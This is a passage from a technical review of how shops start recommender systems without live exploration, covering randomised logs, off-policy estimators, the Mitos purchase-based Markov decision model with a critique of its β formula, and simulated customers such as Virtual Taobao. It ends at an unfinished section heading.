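For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN chose about a tenth of its recommendations uniformly at random and the rest by Thompson sampling. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published the log, which has about 26 million lines and includes the propensities, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. In the campaign that covered all types of clothing, visitors clicked on 0.35% of the random items and 0.50% of those chosen by Thompson sampling.

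The random tenth therefore lost about 30% of its clicks, and the campaign as a whole lost about 3%, or roughly 2,000 clicks. That loss would be within a limit that allowed clicks to fall 5% below normal. However, the random policy chose from only 80 items, all already part of the campaign. Choosing at random from a full catalogue would probably lose many more clicks.

Saito and colleagues had logs from two policies, so they could test the inverse-propensity estimate against a known answer. They used the Thompson sampling log to estimate the random policy's click rate, which was known to be 0.35%. The typical error was about 0.05 percentage points with 300,000 lines. With 10,000 lines it was 0.19 points, more than the difference between the two policies' click rates.

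The video company Kuaishou randomised a smaller share of its recommendations. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that from 22 April to 8 May 2022, the app sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with one drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583, from which the researchers had removed advertisements and other spam. Users did not know about the experiment. The published log covers 27,285 people, who received 1.19 million random videos, alongside 322 million normal recommendations over a month. If they used the app steadily, about one video in 150 was random during the experiment.

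Even so, each random video got only about 156 showings on average. The normal recommendations included 32 million different videos, so the random pool covered fewer than one in 4,000 of them. Kuaishou also kept the probability of an insertion secret for commercial reasons. Researchers can still replay the inserted videos separately from the normal recommendations, because every video in the pool had an equal chance of being inserted. Gao and colleagues also kept user identifiers, which the ZOZOTOWN log lacks, so researchers can follow the same person from one recommendation to the next.

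Like Google and LinkedIn, both companies added a little randomness to a working recommender and limited the randomness by traffic, time and choice of items.

### Getting more from the same amount of data

Uniform random choice is often a poor way to build a log. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulate a site with 10,000 items and evaluate a policy that uses only the ten best. With uniform random choice, 1,000 log lines contain on average one showing of any of those ten items. A log that concentrates on the ten items with the highest predicted rewards needs 1,000 lines to match the accuracy of 100,000 uniform ones, even though the predictions are noisy.

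If the site knows both the policy it wants to evaluate and the reward probabilities, the best logging policy shows each item in proportion to

π(a | s) · √R(s, a)

To evaluate a policy that shows browsers one of the two books at random, with equal probability, the shop should show them the atlas 59% of the time and the thriller 41%. This would also increase sales, with 7.9% of these visitors buying instead of 7.5% under the policy being evaluated.

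But a new shop lacks the knowledge this requires. Douglas and colleagues also prove that when the rewards and the policies to be evaluated later are both unknown, the smallest worst-case error comes from uniform random choice, which the shop's owner has refused.

Logs can be good at comparing similar policies. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, compared two fairly similar algorithms in 10,000 simulations. A standard A/B test picked the worse one 27.5% of the time, while inverse-propensity estimates from a single log did so 9.1% of the time. In an A/B test, one algorithm may happen to get keener visitors, but when both estimates use the same log, a run of keen visitors raises both. This advantage depends on the policies overlapping. It would not help the shop choose between recommending the thriller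 to everyone and recommending the atlas to everyone, because no line in the log would count towards both estimates.

Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in visitors' clicks instead of randomness in the recommender. Even if a site always shows the same list in the same order, different visitors click on different items. Their method replaces the usual weight with the probability of a click on an item under the new policy, divided by that probability under the old one. The estimate is unbiased if the click probabilities are correct, any item that visitors might click under the new policy also had some chance of a click under the old one, and the reward after a click depends only on the item and the visitor.

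In the main simulations, the method had far less bias than the standard estimates. But each list contained all six available items, so the old policy never left anything out. In a test on Kuaishou data with ten videos and six places, a noticeable bias remained because some videos had no chance of a click. A shop with 15,000 titles and three places leaves out almost everything. It also needs a model to estimate the click probabilities for lists it has never shown.

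### Somebody has to have explored

A log can replace a random start for only some choices, because each of these methods uses exploration that has already happened. Yahoo and ZOZOTOWN got theirs by making random recommendations. The Amazon study depended on sudden surges of visitors, and the advertising study on changes in which ads a site displayed. If customers in a given situation have always seen the same thing, a larger log makes the estimate for the existing rule more precise but doesn't test any alternative.

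A shop that has never had a recommender has not tested any recommendations. It can still learn a lot from what customers bought while exploring the catalogue for themselves. But in the example, the purchase log shows only that 36% of searchers and 4% of browsers bought something, and which titles they chose. The shop can't tell from this that recommending the atlas would add nine percentage points among searchers and recommending the thriller only four. To build a recommender from purchases alone, the shop has to assume how a suggestion changes what people buy.

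## Building the first model from purchases made before any recommender

At Mitos, Shani and colleagues had only a record of what customers had bought and browsed before the site made recommendations. From it they built a model that predicts the next purchase of a customer who sees no suggestions, then added assumptions about how a suggestion changes that prediction. The system went live in 2002. By the time they measured its effect on sales, it had been learning from live customers for months, so the result is indirect evidence for the initial model.

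### Counting what customers bought next

The predictive model is a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities of moving between them but, unlike a Markov decision process, no actions. A state is the customer's last one, two or three purchases, in order. If a customer has bought fewer books than that, placeholders fill the empty positions. The model ignores age, gender and all earlier purchases.

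The simplest way to estimate what comes next is to divide one count by another:

P(next is D | A, B, C) = count(A, B, C, D) / count(A, B, C)

If 40 customers bought A, B and C in that order and six of them bought D next, the estimated probability of buying D next is 15%. However, few sequences occur 40 times. A longer history describes the customer better but leaves fewer matching purchases to count.

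| Length of history | Different titles bought next, on average | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | 15.56 | 16,859 |
| Two purchases | 11.98 | 79,640 |
| Three purchases | 3.92 | 89,221 |

After a typical sequence of three purchases, simple counting would give zero probability to all but about four of the shop's 15,000 titles. Shani and colleagues therefore adapted three techniques from models that predict the next word in a sentence.

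Skipping treats later purchases as weaker evidence about the present state. If someone bought A, B, C, D, E and F in that order, the state (A, B, C) gets a full count for D, half a count for E and a quarter for F. The later purchases count because a customer who bought E soon after C might well have bought it straight after C.

Similarity lets a rare state borrow from states that resemble it. Two states score 2 points if their oldest books match, 3 if their middle books match and 4 if their latest books match. The new estimate is half the state's own estimate and half an average over all states, weighted by these points. Suppose everyone who bought A, B and C went on to E, while of those who bought X, B and C, 20% went on to D and 80% to E. The two states share their last two books, so they score 7, and a state scores 9 with itself. If no other state is similar:

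Weighted average for D = (9 × 0 + 7 × 0.20) / (9 + 7) = 8.75%

New estimate for D after A, B, C = ½ × 0 + ½ × 8.75% ≈ 4.4%

D now has a chance in a state where nobody had bought it.

Mixing means averaging the predictions of three models, which look back one, two and three purchases. If the models' probabilities for D are 12%, 6% and 0%, the mixture's is 6%.

Shani and colleagues set all these weights by hand and call some of them ad hoc. They also noticed that the model's probabilities were not calibrated, meaning that purchases with a predicted probability of 5% did not happen 5% of the time. The model's ranking of books was still useful. A ranking is enough for a shop that only wants a list of likely purchases, but the next step at Mitos used the probabilities themselves.

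### How well it predicted purchases

To test the predictions, Shani and colleagues took a year of purchases and removed every title that had sold fewer than 100 copies and every customer who had bought only one. This left 116 titles and 10,820 customers. They built the model from 90% of the customers and used it to predict the purchases of the other 10%. One score measured how often the book a customer bought next was near the top of the model's list. Another gave full credit if that book was first on the list and half credit if it was fifth.

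The baseline was Predictor, a tool in Microsoft's Commerce Server 2000 that builds a decision tree for each item. Every version of the Markov chain that used all three techniques beat every version of Predictor. A version that ignored the order of purchases did worse, which supports the idea that the order is informative. The results were similar on a week of browsing records with 65 items and 6,678 users, except that skipping helped only on the purchase data.

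The 116 titles are less than 1% of the catalogue, and they are the ones with the most data. Skipping, similarity and mixing are meant to fill gaps in the data for rarely bought books, so the test covered the books that needed them least. Shani and colleagues defend the cut by arguing that nobody can reliably predict rare purchases. They accept that the system will therefore not recommend rarely bought books at first.

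The test also measured only how well the model predicted purchases made without recommendations. Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation*, note that ordinary accuracy scores do not correlate with scores for the extra purchases a recommender causes. In a 2002 version of the Mitos paper, Shani and colleagues called testing the decision model on stored purchases useless, because that model picks books for their expected value to the site and would score lower on accuracy than the purely predictive model. They added that convincing a commercial site to compare two systems was "nearly impossible", though Mitos later agreed.

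### Two assumptions about what a suggestion does

To choose suggestions, the shop needs two probabilities for each book in each state: the chance that the customer buys it when the shop suggests it, and the chance when the shop suggests something else. The purchase log contains neither. Shani and colleagues filled the gap with two assumptions:

- Recommending a book multiplies its normal purchase probability by a factor α, which is greater than 1.
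- Recommending a different book multiplies the probability by a factor β, which is less than 1.

They argue that most systems that recommend what people are most likely to buy make the first assumption without stating it. This assumption implies that a suggestion raises sales most for the books people already tend to buy. Sato and colleagues cite the Mitos paper for the assumption and say it is not necessarily true. The bestseller and the obscure novel in the first section are a counterexample, because a suggestion multiplied the bestseller's sales by only 1.05 and the novel's by 4.

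Fixed values for both factors can also break the arithmetic. If α were always 2, a book with a 60% chance would have a 120% chance once the shop recommended it. Shani and colleagues instead tied the increase to a quantity called lift, the book's probability in the present state divided by its overall probability:

lift = p(r | s) / p(r)

A lift of 5 means that customers in this state are five times as likely as usual to buy book r next. Earlier work by Kitts and colleagues had found that recommendations raise sales most when lift is high. The formula for α is

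α = (γ + p(r)) / p(r)

where γ is a small constant, which they set at 0.001. Suppose a book makes up 1% of purchases overall and 5% of purchases in the present state. Then α = (0.001 + 0.01) / 0.01 = 1.1, and a recommendation raises the chance of a purchase from 0.05 to 0.055. That increase of half a percentage point is γ times the lift of 5, and the same holds for any book:

α · p(r | s) = p(r | s) + γ · lift

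So α varies by book. A book with a hundredth of the sales, 0.01% overall and 0.05% in the state, has the same lift and gains the same half a percentage point, but its α is 11. The formula assumes that a suggestion can make a rare book many times more likely to sell, if its buyers tend to have bought the same things as this customer.

Nothing in the log supports setting γ to 0.001 rather than 0.01 or 0.0001. A wrong value would do limited damage, because γ scales every book's gain by the same factor and so hardly changes which book ranks first. But if lift poorly predicts how customers respond, the shop will suggest the wrong books until live data correct the estimates.

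### A problem in the formula for β

The formula for β follows from the idea that the probabilities of all possible purchases should add up correctly. In the 2002 version, Shani and colleagues say that they adjust β so that the sum is 1. The 2005 paper gives an explicit solution, in which n is the number of titles:

β = [ 1 − Σᵣ′ αᵣ′ · p(r′ | s) ] / [ (n − 1) · p(r | s) ] + α

Multiplying both sides by p(r | s) makes the formula easier to read:

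β · p(r | s) = α · p(r | s) − c, where c = [ Σᵣ′ αᵣ′ · p(r′ | s) − 1 ] / (n − 1)

The left side is the chance that the customer buys the book when the shop suggests another one. When the shop suggests the book itself, the chance is α · p(r | s), so the two chances differ by c, which is the same for every book in the state. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary shop with four books, again with γ = 0.001. Book A is the one from the example above.

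| Book | Overall share of purchases | Lift | No recommendations | This book recommended | Another book recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5 | 5.00% | 5.50% | 5.21% |
| B | 11% | 2 | 22.00% | 22.20% | 21.91% |
| C | 28% | 1 | 28.00% | 28.10% | 27.81% |
| D | 60% | 0.75 | 45.00% | 45.08% | 44.78% |

The gap between the last two columns is 0.29 percentage points for every book, although the paper's stated assumption is that this gap grows with lift. For book A, β is 1.04, which contradicts the assumption that β is below 1. It means the customer is more likely to buy A when the shop recommends something else than when it recommends nothing. This happens to any book whose lift exceeds the sum of all lifts divided by n − 1, a threshold slightly above the average lift.

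The purchase probabilities also leave out the chance that a customer buys nothing. If the shop recommends A, they are 5.50%, 21.91%, 27.81% and 44.78%, which add up to 100%. But the paper lists buying nothing as one of the customer's three options and requires the purchase probabilities to sum to less than 1.

The gaps are equal because the total must be 1 whichever book the shop suggests. Replacing one suggestion with another subtracts the first book's gap from the total and adds the second's, so the total stays the same only if the two gaps are equal.

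The formula may have behaved differently in the running system, because Shani and colleagues replace any negative β with a very small positive number and rescale the probabilities. That correction could affect most of the estimates in a catalogue of 15,000 titles, since nearly all of them have almost no chance of being bought in a given state. The formula matters only for the starting values, because records of real responses to recommendations later replace the assumptions.

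### Finding the best policy

With purchase probabilities in place and net profit as the reward, the shop has a complete Markov decision process and can calculate the best policy for it. Shani and colleagues used policy iteration:

1. Start with the policy that picks the suggestion with the highest immediate reward in each state.
2. Calculate the value of every state under the current policy, using the Bellman equation.
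3. In each state, switch to the suggestion that gives the highest reward plus discounted future value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no suggestion changes.

The procedure always ends with the best policy for the model. At Mitos it needed only a few rounds, because customers rarely return to an earlier state. A purchase history cannot get shorter, and if customers often buy one book and then another, they seldom buy the two in the reverse order.

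Each round would still have taken too long if it covered every possible sequence, so the system skipped states that did not occur in the data. If no customer had bought X, Y and Z in that order, it valued the sequence at the profit on Z alone and counted nothing for later purchases. If a customer later reached such a state, the system computed suggestions then, using the gap-filling techniques.

Shani and colleagues admit that this shortcut is risky in general. They argue that customers are very unlikely to enter unseen states and that profits differ little between books, so the system should miss no "hidden treasures". But the log only records what customers bought without suggestions. If a good suggestion could lead customers to a new and profitable sequence of purchases, this initial model would undervalue it.

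Showing three suggestions at once is another problem, because 15,000 titles can form about 560 billion different sets of three. Shani and colleagues assume that a book's chances depend only on whether the shop suggests it, whatever appears beside it. Each book then has its own score:

Δ(s, r) = [ P(buys r | r suggested) − P(buys r | r not suggested) ] · V(s · r)

V(s · r) is the value of the state the customer enters by buying r, including the profit on r. The shop scores each book and recommends the three with the highest scores. Shani and colleagues prove that no other set of three does better if the assumption holds, but they expect the assumption to fail sometimes. A moderately priced cookbook looks like a bargain beside very expensive ones, and each book's chance of being bought probably falls as the list gets longer.

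The formula for β could also change which book scores highest. Suppose a sale of book A is worth €4 to the four-book shop and a sale of D is worth €5. If gains follow lift, as the stated assumption requires, recommending A adds 0.5% of €4, or 2 cents, while recommending D adds less than half a cent. Under the formula as printed, both gains are 0.29 percentage points, so D scores higher only because it is worth more. A system using the uncorrected formula would always suggest the most valuable book, regardless of how well it suits the customer.

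With all the shortcuts, building the model for 15,231 titles took 112 seconds. Predictor needed almost an hour.

### The results at Mitos

After the system had been live for almost a year, Shani and colleagues used the updated model to simulate customers. They compared four ways of choosing suggestions, with 10,000 simulated visits for each.

| Policy | Average discounted profit (shekels) |
|---|---|
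| Best policy for the decision model | 118.5 |
| Likeliest next purchase | 117.0 |
| Highest probability times profit | 116.1 |
| Highest lift | 112.8 |

The decision model's policy performed best, as expected, because the simulated customers followed that model's assumptions exactly. It beat recommending the most likely book by only 1.3%. Shani and colleagues conclude that the predictive model alone gives very good results. Lift alone performed worst, although the initial model used it to estimate how customers respond.

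In the live test, the researchers randomly assigned customers to get suggestions from either the decision model or the predictive model. They compared profit per visit, leaving out the first book of each visit because customers had chosen it before seeing any suggestions. Profit was 28% higher with the decision model. When the researchers randomly reassigned the customers' profits to the two groups 10,000 times, 8% of the reassignments produced a difference at least that large. They call the result significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.08), but it misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.16.

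The 28% is also hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. Customers who saw the decision model's suggestions bought 6.8% more items (p = 0.15), at prices 4% higher on average (p = 0.04). If the 6.8% includes the first book, and an average visit has 1.97 items, these customers bought about 14% more books after the first one. Together with the higher prices, that would raise income by about 18%. Larger profit margins could explain the rest. The simulated difference was only 1.3%, and although leaving out the first book might roughly double it, it would still be far below the live result. The simplest explanation is that the decision model helped somewhat, but the live test overstated the gain because profits were noisy.

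The test doesn't measure how much the initial model helped, because both systems started from the same purchase data and were updated with data from all customers. It compares two ways of using the log, almost a year after launch. By then, a system that had started at random might have caught up or might still have been far behind.

The 17% drop in profit during the week without recommendations is better evidence of whether recommendations help at all, despite the doubts about that particular week. But the recommender had been running for about seven months by March 2003, and a single week may not show how customers behave once they get used to its absence. Sharma and colleagues expect that people would put more effort into searching if a site removed all its recommendations. Similarly, the data behind the initial model came from customers who had to find books for themselves, and those customers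 may search less once suggestions appear.

The Mitos results show that a shop was willing to launch a recommender built entirely from earlier purchases and keep it running for well over a year. Shani and colleagues report no sales figures for the first weeks, when the system depended most on its initial model.

### What a good start is worth

Most later systems start with better data because they replace an existing recommender. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube logs each recommendation with its probability, trains new policies on these logs and tests each version on a small share of traffic. Meta trains its bidding policy on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are costly. Companies with logs like these can estimate how people respond to recommendations, which Mitos had to assume.

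Pinterest's *RecoMind* compares two reinforcement learners with the same structure. The first started from a model trained on 700 million sessions to predict users' immediate reactions to videos, and the second started from random initial settings. After 500,000 training steps, the second still performed worse than the first had at the start.

This comparison used a simulation with 100 users and 100,000 videos, in which the same prediction model generated the users' reactions. The prepared learner therefore started with perfect predictions of how these users would respond to the next video, which it would not have for real people. In a live test on 40 million users, the finished system increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The control group used the existing prediction model, and no group used a learner that had started at random.

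*Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) measures performance before any online training in two simulated environments. A policy prepared with the help of a language model earned 5.11 and 6.35 points per session, while the best of three untrained learners earned 1.96 and 2.43. This large head start did not come from purchase records.

*BLOB* (Sakhi and Rohde, 2020) comes closer to the situation at Mitos. It compares four recommenders in RecoGym, a simulator in which users both browse products on their own and respond to recommendations. One recommender learned only from 20,000 browsing sessions, one only from a log of recommendations, and one from both, while the fourth chose at random. The paper also controls how well browsing predicts responses to recommendations. The harder version, with 100 products, had 50 swaps, so that interest in one product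 could show up as clicks on recommendations for another.

| Data used | Click rate when browsing predicts responses | Click rate after the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing only | 2.42% | 0.76% |
| Recommendation log only | 1.37% | 1.21% |
| Both | 2.42% | 1.57% |
| None (random choice) | 1.09% | 1.11% |

When natural interest predicts clicks well, browsing data more than double the click rate of a random start, and adding a small recommendation log doesn't help. A recommender that uses only browsing data does about a third worse than random choice when natural interest predicts clicks poorly. In a similar test with 1,000 products and 500 swaps, it only matched random choice. Combining browsing data with a recommendation log protects against this mismatch, but the log in this experiment came from a policy that deliberately explored, and a shop without a recommender has no such log.

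That many swaps is an extreme case, and real customers' responses probably follow their interests more closely. The initial model can also tolerate considerable error in the size of those responses. *RecoGym* (2018) explains that a model cannot learn the actual click rates in its simulator from browsing data, but can rank the products correctly as long as noise does not break the connection between interest and clicks. At Mitos, too, the predicted probabilities were unreliable but the rankings were still useful.

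However, some clicks come from people who would have acted anyway, whom *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls "voluntary buyers". Sato and colleagues tested how much this matters on partly simulated data, where they knew the effect of every recommendation. When the items were individual products, recommending at random caused about 0.2 extra purchases per 100 recommendations. Recommending the most popular products caused 4.5, and a method that learned from logs of past recommendations, each made with a known probability, caused 9.0.

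By this measure, starting from purchase records achieved only about half of the possible gain, but it was still far better than a random start. But the purchases came from a simulated site that already made recommendations, so the popularity figures partly reflected what the site had been promoting.

Published live tests have not isolated the value of an initial model built from earlier purchases. Doing so would require giving some customers the untrained system, which owners object to. A shop could more easily compare its initial model with a list of bestsellers in the first weeks after launch. The more elaborate model may not sell more. In the same experiment by Sato and colleagues, a standard personalised method trained on purchases caused 4.3 extra sales per 100 recommendations, slightly fewer than the list of popular products.

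## Training on simulated customers learned from logs

If an owner won't let a learner experiment on real customers, the shop can build artificial ones. It uses its log to fit a model that generates customers and predicts how each responds to what the shop shows. The learner can then start at random, because a bad suggestion wastes only computing time, and real customers see only the finished policy's suggestions. The Mitos decision model was a simple early customer model of this kind. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, describe a far more ambitious one for Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. They hoped that a policy trained on it would do equally well on the real site, or at least be a good starting point that would need less tuning there.

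### How Virtual Taobao makes its customers

The project dealt with product search. A customer sends a request, and the search engine sorts the matching products and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, goes to the next page or leaves. The engine's action is a list of numbers that controls the sorting, and its reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

To generate customers, Shi and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial customers, each with a request, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The usual version produced mostly the commonest kinds of customer, so the researchers gave the generator a broader goal:

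maximise E[ D(x) + α · H(types) − β · KL(types, real types) ]

D(x) is the discriminator's score for an artificial customer x. H is larger when the customer types are more evenly mixed, and KL measures how far the mix is from the real one. Suppose three types make up 60%, 30% and 10% of real customers. With α = β = 1, the values used at Taobao, a generator that had collapsed to 90%, 9% and 1% would score 0.12 on the two added terms, and the correct mix would score 0.90. The terms slightly favor a mix more even than the real one (47%, 33% and 19% would score 0.99), so the discriminator is still needed to keep the mix realistic. Among a million generated customers, the shares by search category and purchasing power were close to the real ones.

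The model also has to imitate what customers do. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, predicts each recorded response from the situation in which it occurred. Its errors build up, because one wrong prediction leads to a situation that is rare in the log, where the next prediction is worse. Shi and colleagues instead trained an imitation customer and an imitation search engine together:

1. An artificial customer arrives, and the imitation engine chooses an action.
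2. The customer model chooses to buy, turn the page or leave, given the customer's features, the engine's action and the page number. This continues until the visit ends.
3. A discriminator learns to tell these visits from recorded ones.
4. The customer model and the imitation engine are rewarded for visits that the discriminator can't tell from real ones, and both are updated.

After many rounds the researchers kept the customer model, and the learner took the place of the imitation engine.

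*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises the result because the engine's action is a vector of 27 numbers that stands for no specific product, and because the action doesn't affect the customer's next round. When a simulated customer turns the page, only the page number changes, so someone who has seen three useless pages reacts to the fourth just as they would after three good ones. The simulation therefore can't show customers losing patience with the shop over weeks, which is the harm owners fear most.

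### How one wrong estimate takes over a policy

A learner that explores a simulator freely will find the simulator's errors and favor those that overstate the reward. Suppose a shop has 50 titles. Customers buy each of 49 titles 10% of the time when the shop suggests it, and the simulator has these rates right. They buy the fiftieth only 1% of the time, but the simulator puts it at 15%. The old policy suggested all the titles equally often, so its real sales rate was 9.8% and its simulated rate is 10.1%, which makes the simulator look accurate.

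Now let the learner adjust its policy in rounds, changing each title's share of suggestions in proportion to its simulated sales rate.

| Rounds of training | Share of suggestions for the timetable | Simulated sales rate | Real sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 13% | 10.7% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 54% | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 90% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 99% | 14.9% | 1.1% |

Each round of training appears to improve the policy, but the finished policy would cut the shop's sales by almost nine-tenths. Although the simulator's average error across the catalogue is under 0.3 percentage points, training moves nearly all the suggestions to the one title where the error is large.

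Unbiased errors cause a milder version of the problem. If 15,000 titles each had a 10% chance of selling, and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest estimate would be about 14%. Errors can also compound over a sequence of suggestions (*Autonomous Information Seeking*, 2026).

If the simulator overestimates a policy's performance, the shop discovers the error once the policy goes live. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that underestimates may do more harm in the long run, because the shop discards a good policy before any customer sees it.

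Shi and colleagues ran into the problem themselves, when a powerful learning algorithm did well in Virtual Taobao and poorly on the real site. They had noticed that the simulator was more accurate for policies that resembled the old one. Most recorded actions were small, in the sense that the vector of numbers had a small length, ‖a‖. They therefore reduced the reward for large actions:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / ( 1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0) )

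With the paper's settings, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, a purchase counts in full after an action of length 0.01, two-thirds after one of length 0.51 and half after one of length 1.01. On the live site, policies trained with this penalty always sold more than policies trained without it. However, the penalty can also suppress good recommendations. In the bookshop, cutting the timetable's reward by more than a third would stop the takeover, but the same cut would hide a neglected title that really did sell at 15%.

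In 2015, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, called accurate simulators "notoriously hard to learn", especially for advertising, and used confidence tests on logs instead. They give no measurements to support this, but it probably reflects experience, because Theocharous had written about the simulator approach two years earlier.

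### The live result, and where the log came from

On the live Taobao site, 10.1% of the pages shown by the policy trained in the simulator led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies trained directly on the log. The 9.6% policy imitated actions that had come before purchases, and the 9.8% policy was also trained to avoid actions that had not led to one. Revenue was more than 2% higher with the simulator-trained policy.

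Shi and colleagues measured this gain on real customers but give no confidence intervals. They also report no comparison with Taobao's usual search engine, so a site owner can't tell from these figures whether the new policy should have replaced that engine.

The roughly 400 million records in Virtual Taobao's log came from a random search policy run on a test group of live customers. Virtual Taobao therefore still depended on random exploration, though the researchers could reuse one batch of it as often as they liked. They write that the log could have come from any policy, but they didn't test this. A customer model trained on a fixed rule's log would have to extrapolate how people respond to anything the rule never showed. Random actions also probably bothered Taobao's customers less than random books would bother a bookshop's, because the engine was still sorting products that matched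 the request.

A simulator also becomes less useful as its data gets older. Shi and colleagues trained policies in simulators built from one day's data, then tested them in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. After a month, the policy trained in the behaviour-cloning simulator did worse than random choice. The policy trained in the simulator built with their own method lost its advantage more slowly.

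### Later simulators and real outcomes

Several groups soon built on the idea. *Toward Simulating Environments in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (2019) used a generative adversarial network to train and evaluate recommenders before launch. At the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, Shang, Meng and Li addressed confounding by factors missing from the log in *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2019). They modelled these factors as a third, hidden participant and learned its behaviour along with that of the other two.

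Most recent simulators use language models, which read a description or a picture of the page and choose a given shopper's next action. They can produce convincing visits, but the recommender needs them to predict how shoppers will respond to a change, which *SimGym* (2026) points out is different from behaving like a shopper.

In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what page follows each action, then to explain why a real shopper's choice was better than three alternatives. Across 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, the model's predictions of how many pages people would visit correlated better with the real results than earlier simulators' predictions did. But they used rank correlation, which measures whether the results are in the right order, not whether the differences between them are the right size.

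In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) took two ranking policies that a large Asian shopping platform had compared in a live test, ran each on 5,000 simulated users, and compared the size of the simulated difference in click rates with the real difference.

| Simulator | Simulated effect as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|
| Small language model without special training | 0.4% |
| AlignUSER | 2% |
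| Shop-R1 | 16% |
| Customer-R1 | 19% |
| STA | 30% |
| OPTD, the researchers' own method | 71% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 158% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 215% |

All eight got the direction of the effect right, but none came within a quarter of its true size. If every effect were wrong by the same factor, training would suffer little, because the best policy would still rank first. Testing one pair of policies can't show whether the factor is constant. Chance may also explain part of the spread in the results. If each simulated user saw 20 items and clicked on 5% of them, two groups of 5,000 users would typically differ by about 2% of the click rate even under identical policies. The comparison also put AlignUSER at a disadvantage by running it on a smaller language model than in its original paper.

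A broader test at Amazon was less encouraging. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) used a general-purpose language model to replay 67 past tests of marketing designs. Each simulation showed both versions to 1,000 artificial customers based on real ones. The predicted effects were far too large. They had the right sign in 70% of tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%, and a repeat of the live test would agree with the original only 69% of the time. The simulation led to the same decision as the real results (launch, reject or keep testing) in 41% of cases, compared with a third for guessing.

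Hut and Masoero then corrected the simulator by comparing its predictions of customers' behaviour before each test with what those customers had actually done. On 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. Much of the improvement may come simply from shrinking the predictions, since most real effects were small.

These studies all use a simulator to evaluate policies that people had already chosen. Training a policy in the simulator is a harder test of it, because training favors policies that the simulator overrates. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* says that a policy trained on a language model's preferences may get worse early in live training, because real users differ from simulated ones. It therefore adds a second policy that learns from live feedback.

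### Checking the simulator on a sample of customers

A shop eventually has to compare its simulator with reality. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) ask how to do this when trying a worse action is expensive. They consider an operator that runs many similar units, such as stores, using the policy that is best in a simulator fitted to old data, though conditions may have changed since then.

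Updating the simulator from ordinary sales requires no experiments, but it can miss a change in the results of any action that the policy never takes. A store that sells out doesn't learn whether a larger order would also have sold, so the simulator's estimate for the larger order still rests on the old data. The resulting loss can grow with the square of time. In one constructed case, the neglected option improves steadily for as long as the operator ignores it. If it improves by €1 a day, the operator is at least €2,500 behind the best fixed plan 100 days after that option becomes the better choice, and at least €10,000 behind after 200 days.

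The operator can look for such changes by exploring everywhere, which changes the policy that every unit follows and has no set end. The alternative is an experiment. The operator picks a sample of units and a period in advance, assigns the test actions at random within the sample and leaves all other units on the current policy. Before it starts, the simulator calculates a price:

price = V(current policy) − V(current policy with the experiment) ≤ C

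Both values come from the updated simulator, and C is the most the operator will pay at each review.

Parikh and colleagues compared these options on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When unsold stock was expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, free updating did best. When demand shifted at many machines in ways that ordinary sales did not reveal, experiments raised the total reward by a median of 72%. Updating alone raised it by 51%. Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule, which both explored on every machine, raised it by 50% and 35%, respectively.

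The contrast was greatest when nothing had changed and mistakes caused large losses. Experiments then lost about 2% of the original policy's value, close to the loss calculated beforehand, while the upper-confidence-bound rule lost 16–30% and Thompson sampling lost 87–96%. However, each exploring rule ran with a single setting and no limit on its losses, whereas LinkedIn's engineers restrict how far their Thompson sampling may depart from the usual choices.

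The simulator was useful for deciding whether to experiment and estimating what it would cost, but not for choosing which experiments to run, because picking them at random worked equally well.

The study uses no real data, and its assumptions only partly fit a shop. It assumes that units don't affect one another, but a book that sells well to some customers may become popular with others. It also assumes that all units respond by the same fixed rules. Only the mix of hidden conditions, such as high or low demand, can change, and only gradually. The lead over free updating also shrank to 2% in a small fleet where demand reversed every 256 days, so seasonal businesses may benefit less.

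The most important assumption is that the simulator was exactly right about the past. A customer model learned from logs doesn't meet it, and the cap on calculated losses gives little protection against the model's mistakes. In the shop with the railway timetable, the simulator's best policy suggests the timetable to everyone. The calculated loss from experimenting with the other 49 titles would be five sales per 100 suggestions, when the experiment would actually gain nine. Parikh and colleagues prove that the real loss can exceed the calculated loss by at most an amount proportional to the number of units tested and the size of the simulator's errors, but the shop doesn't know how large those errors are.

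A traffic cap would still limit the loss, because it doesn't depend on the simulator. Even a small trial of the timetable policy would soon expose the mistake, because after 200 suggestions the shop would have made about two sales instead of the 30 the simulator predicted.

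## Learning a policy from recommendation logs without leaving their coverage

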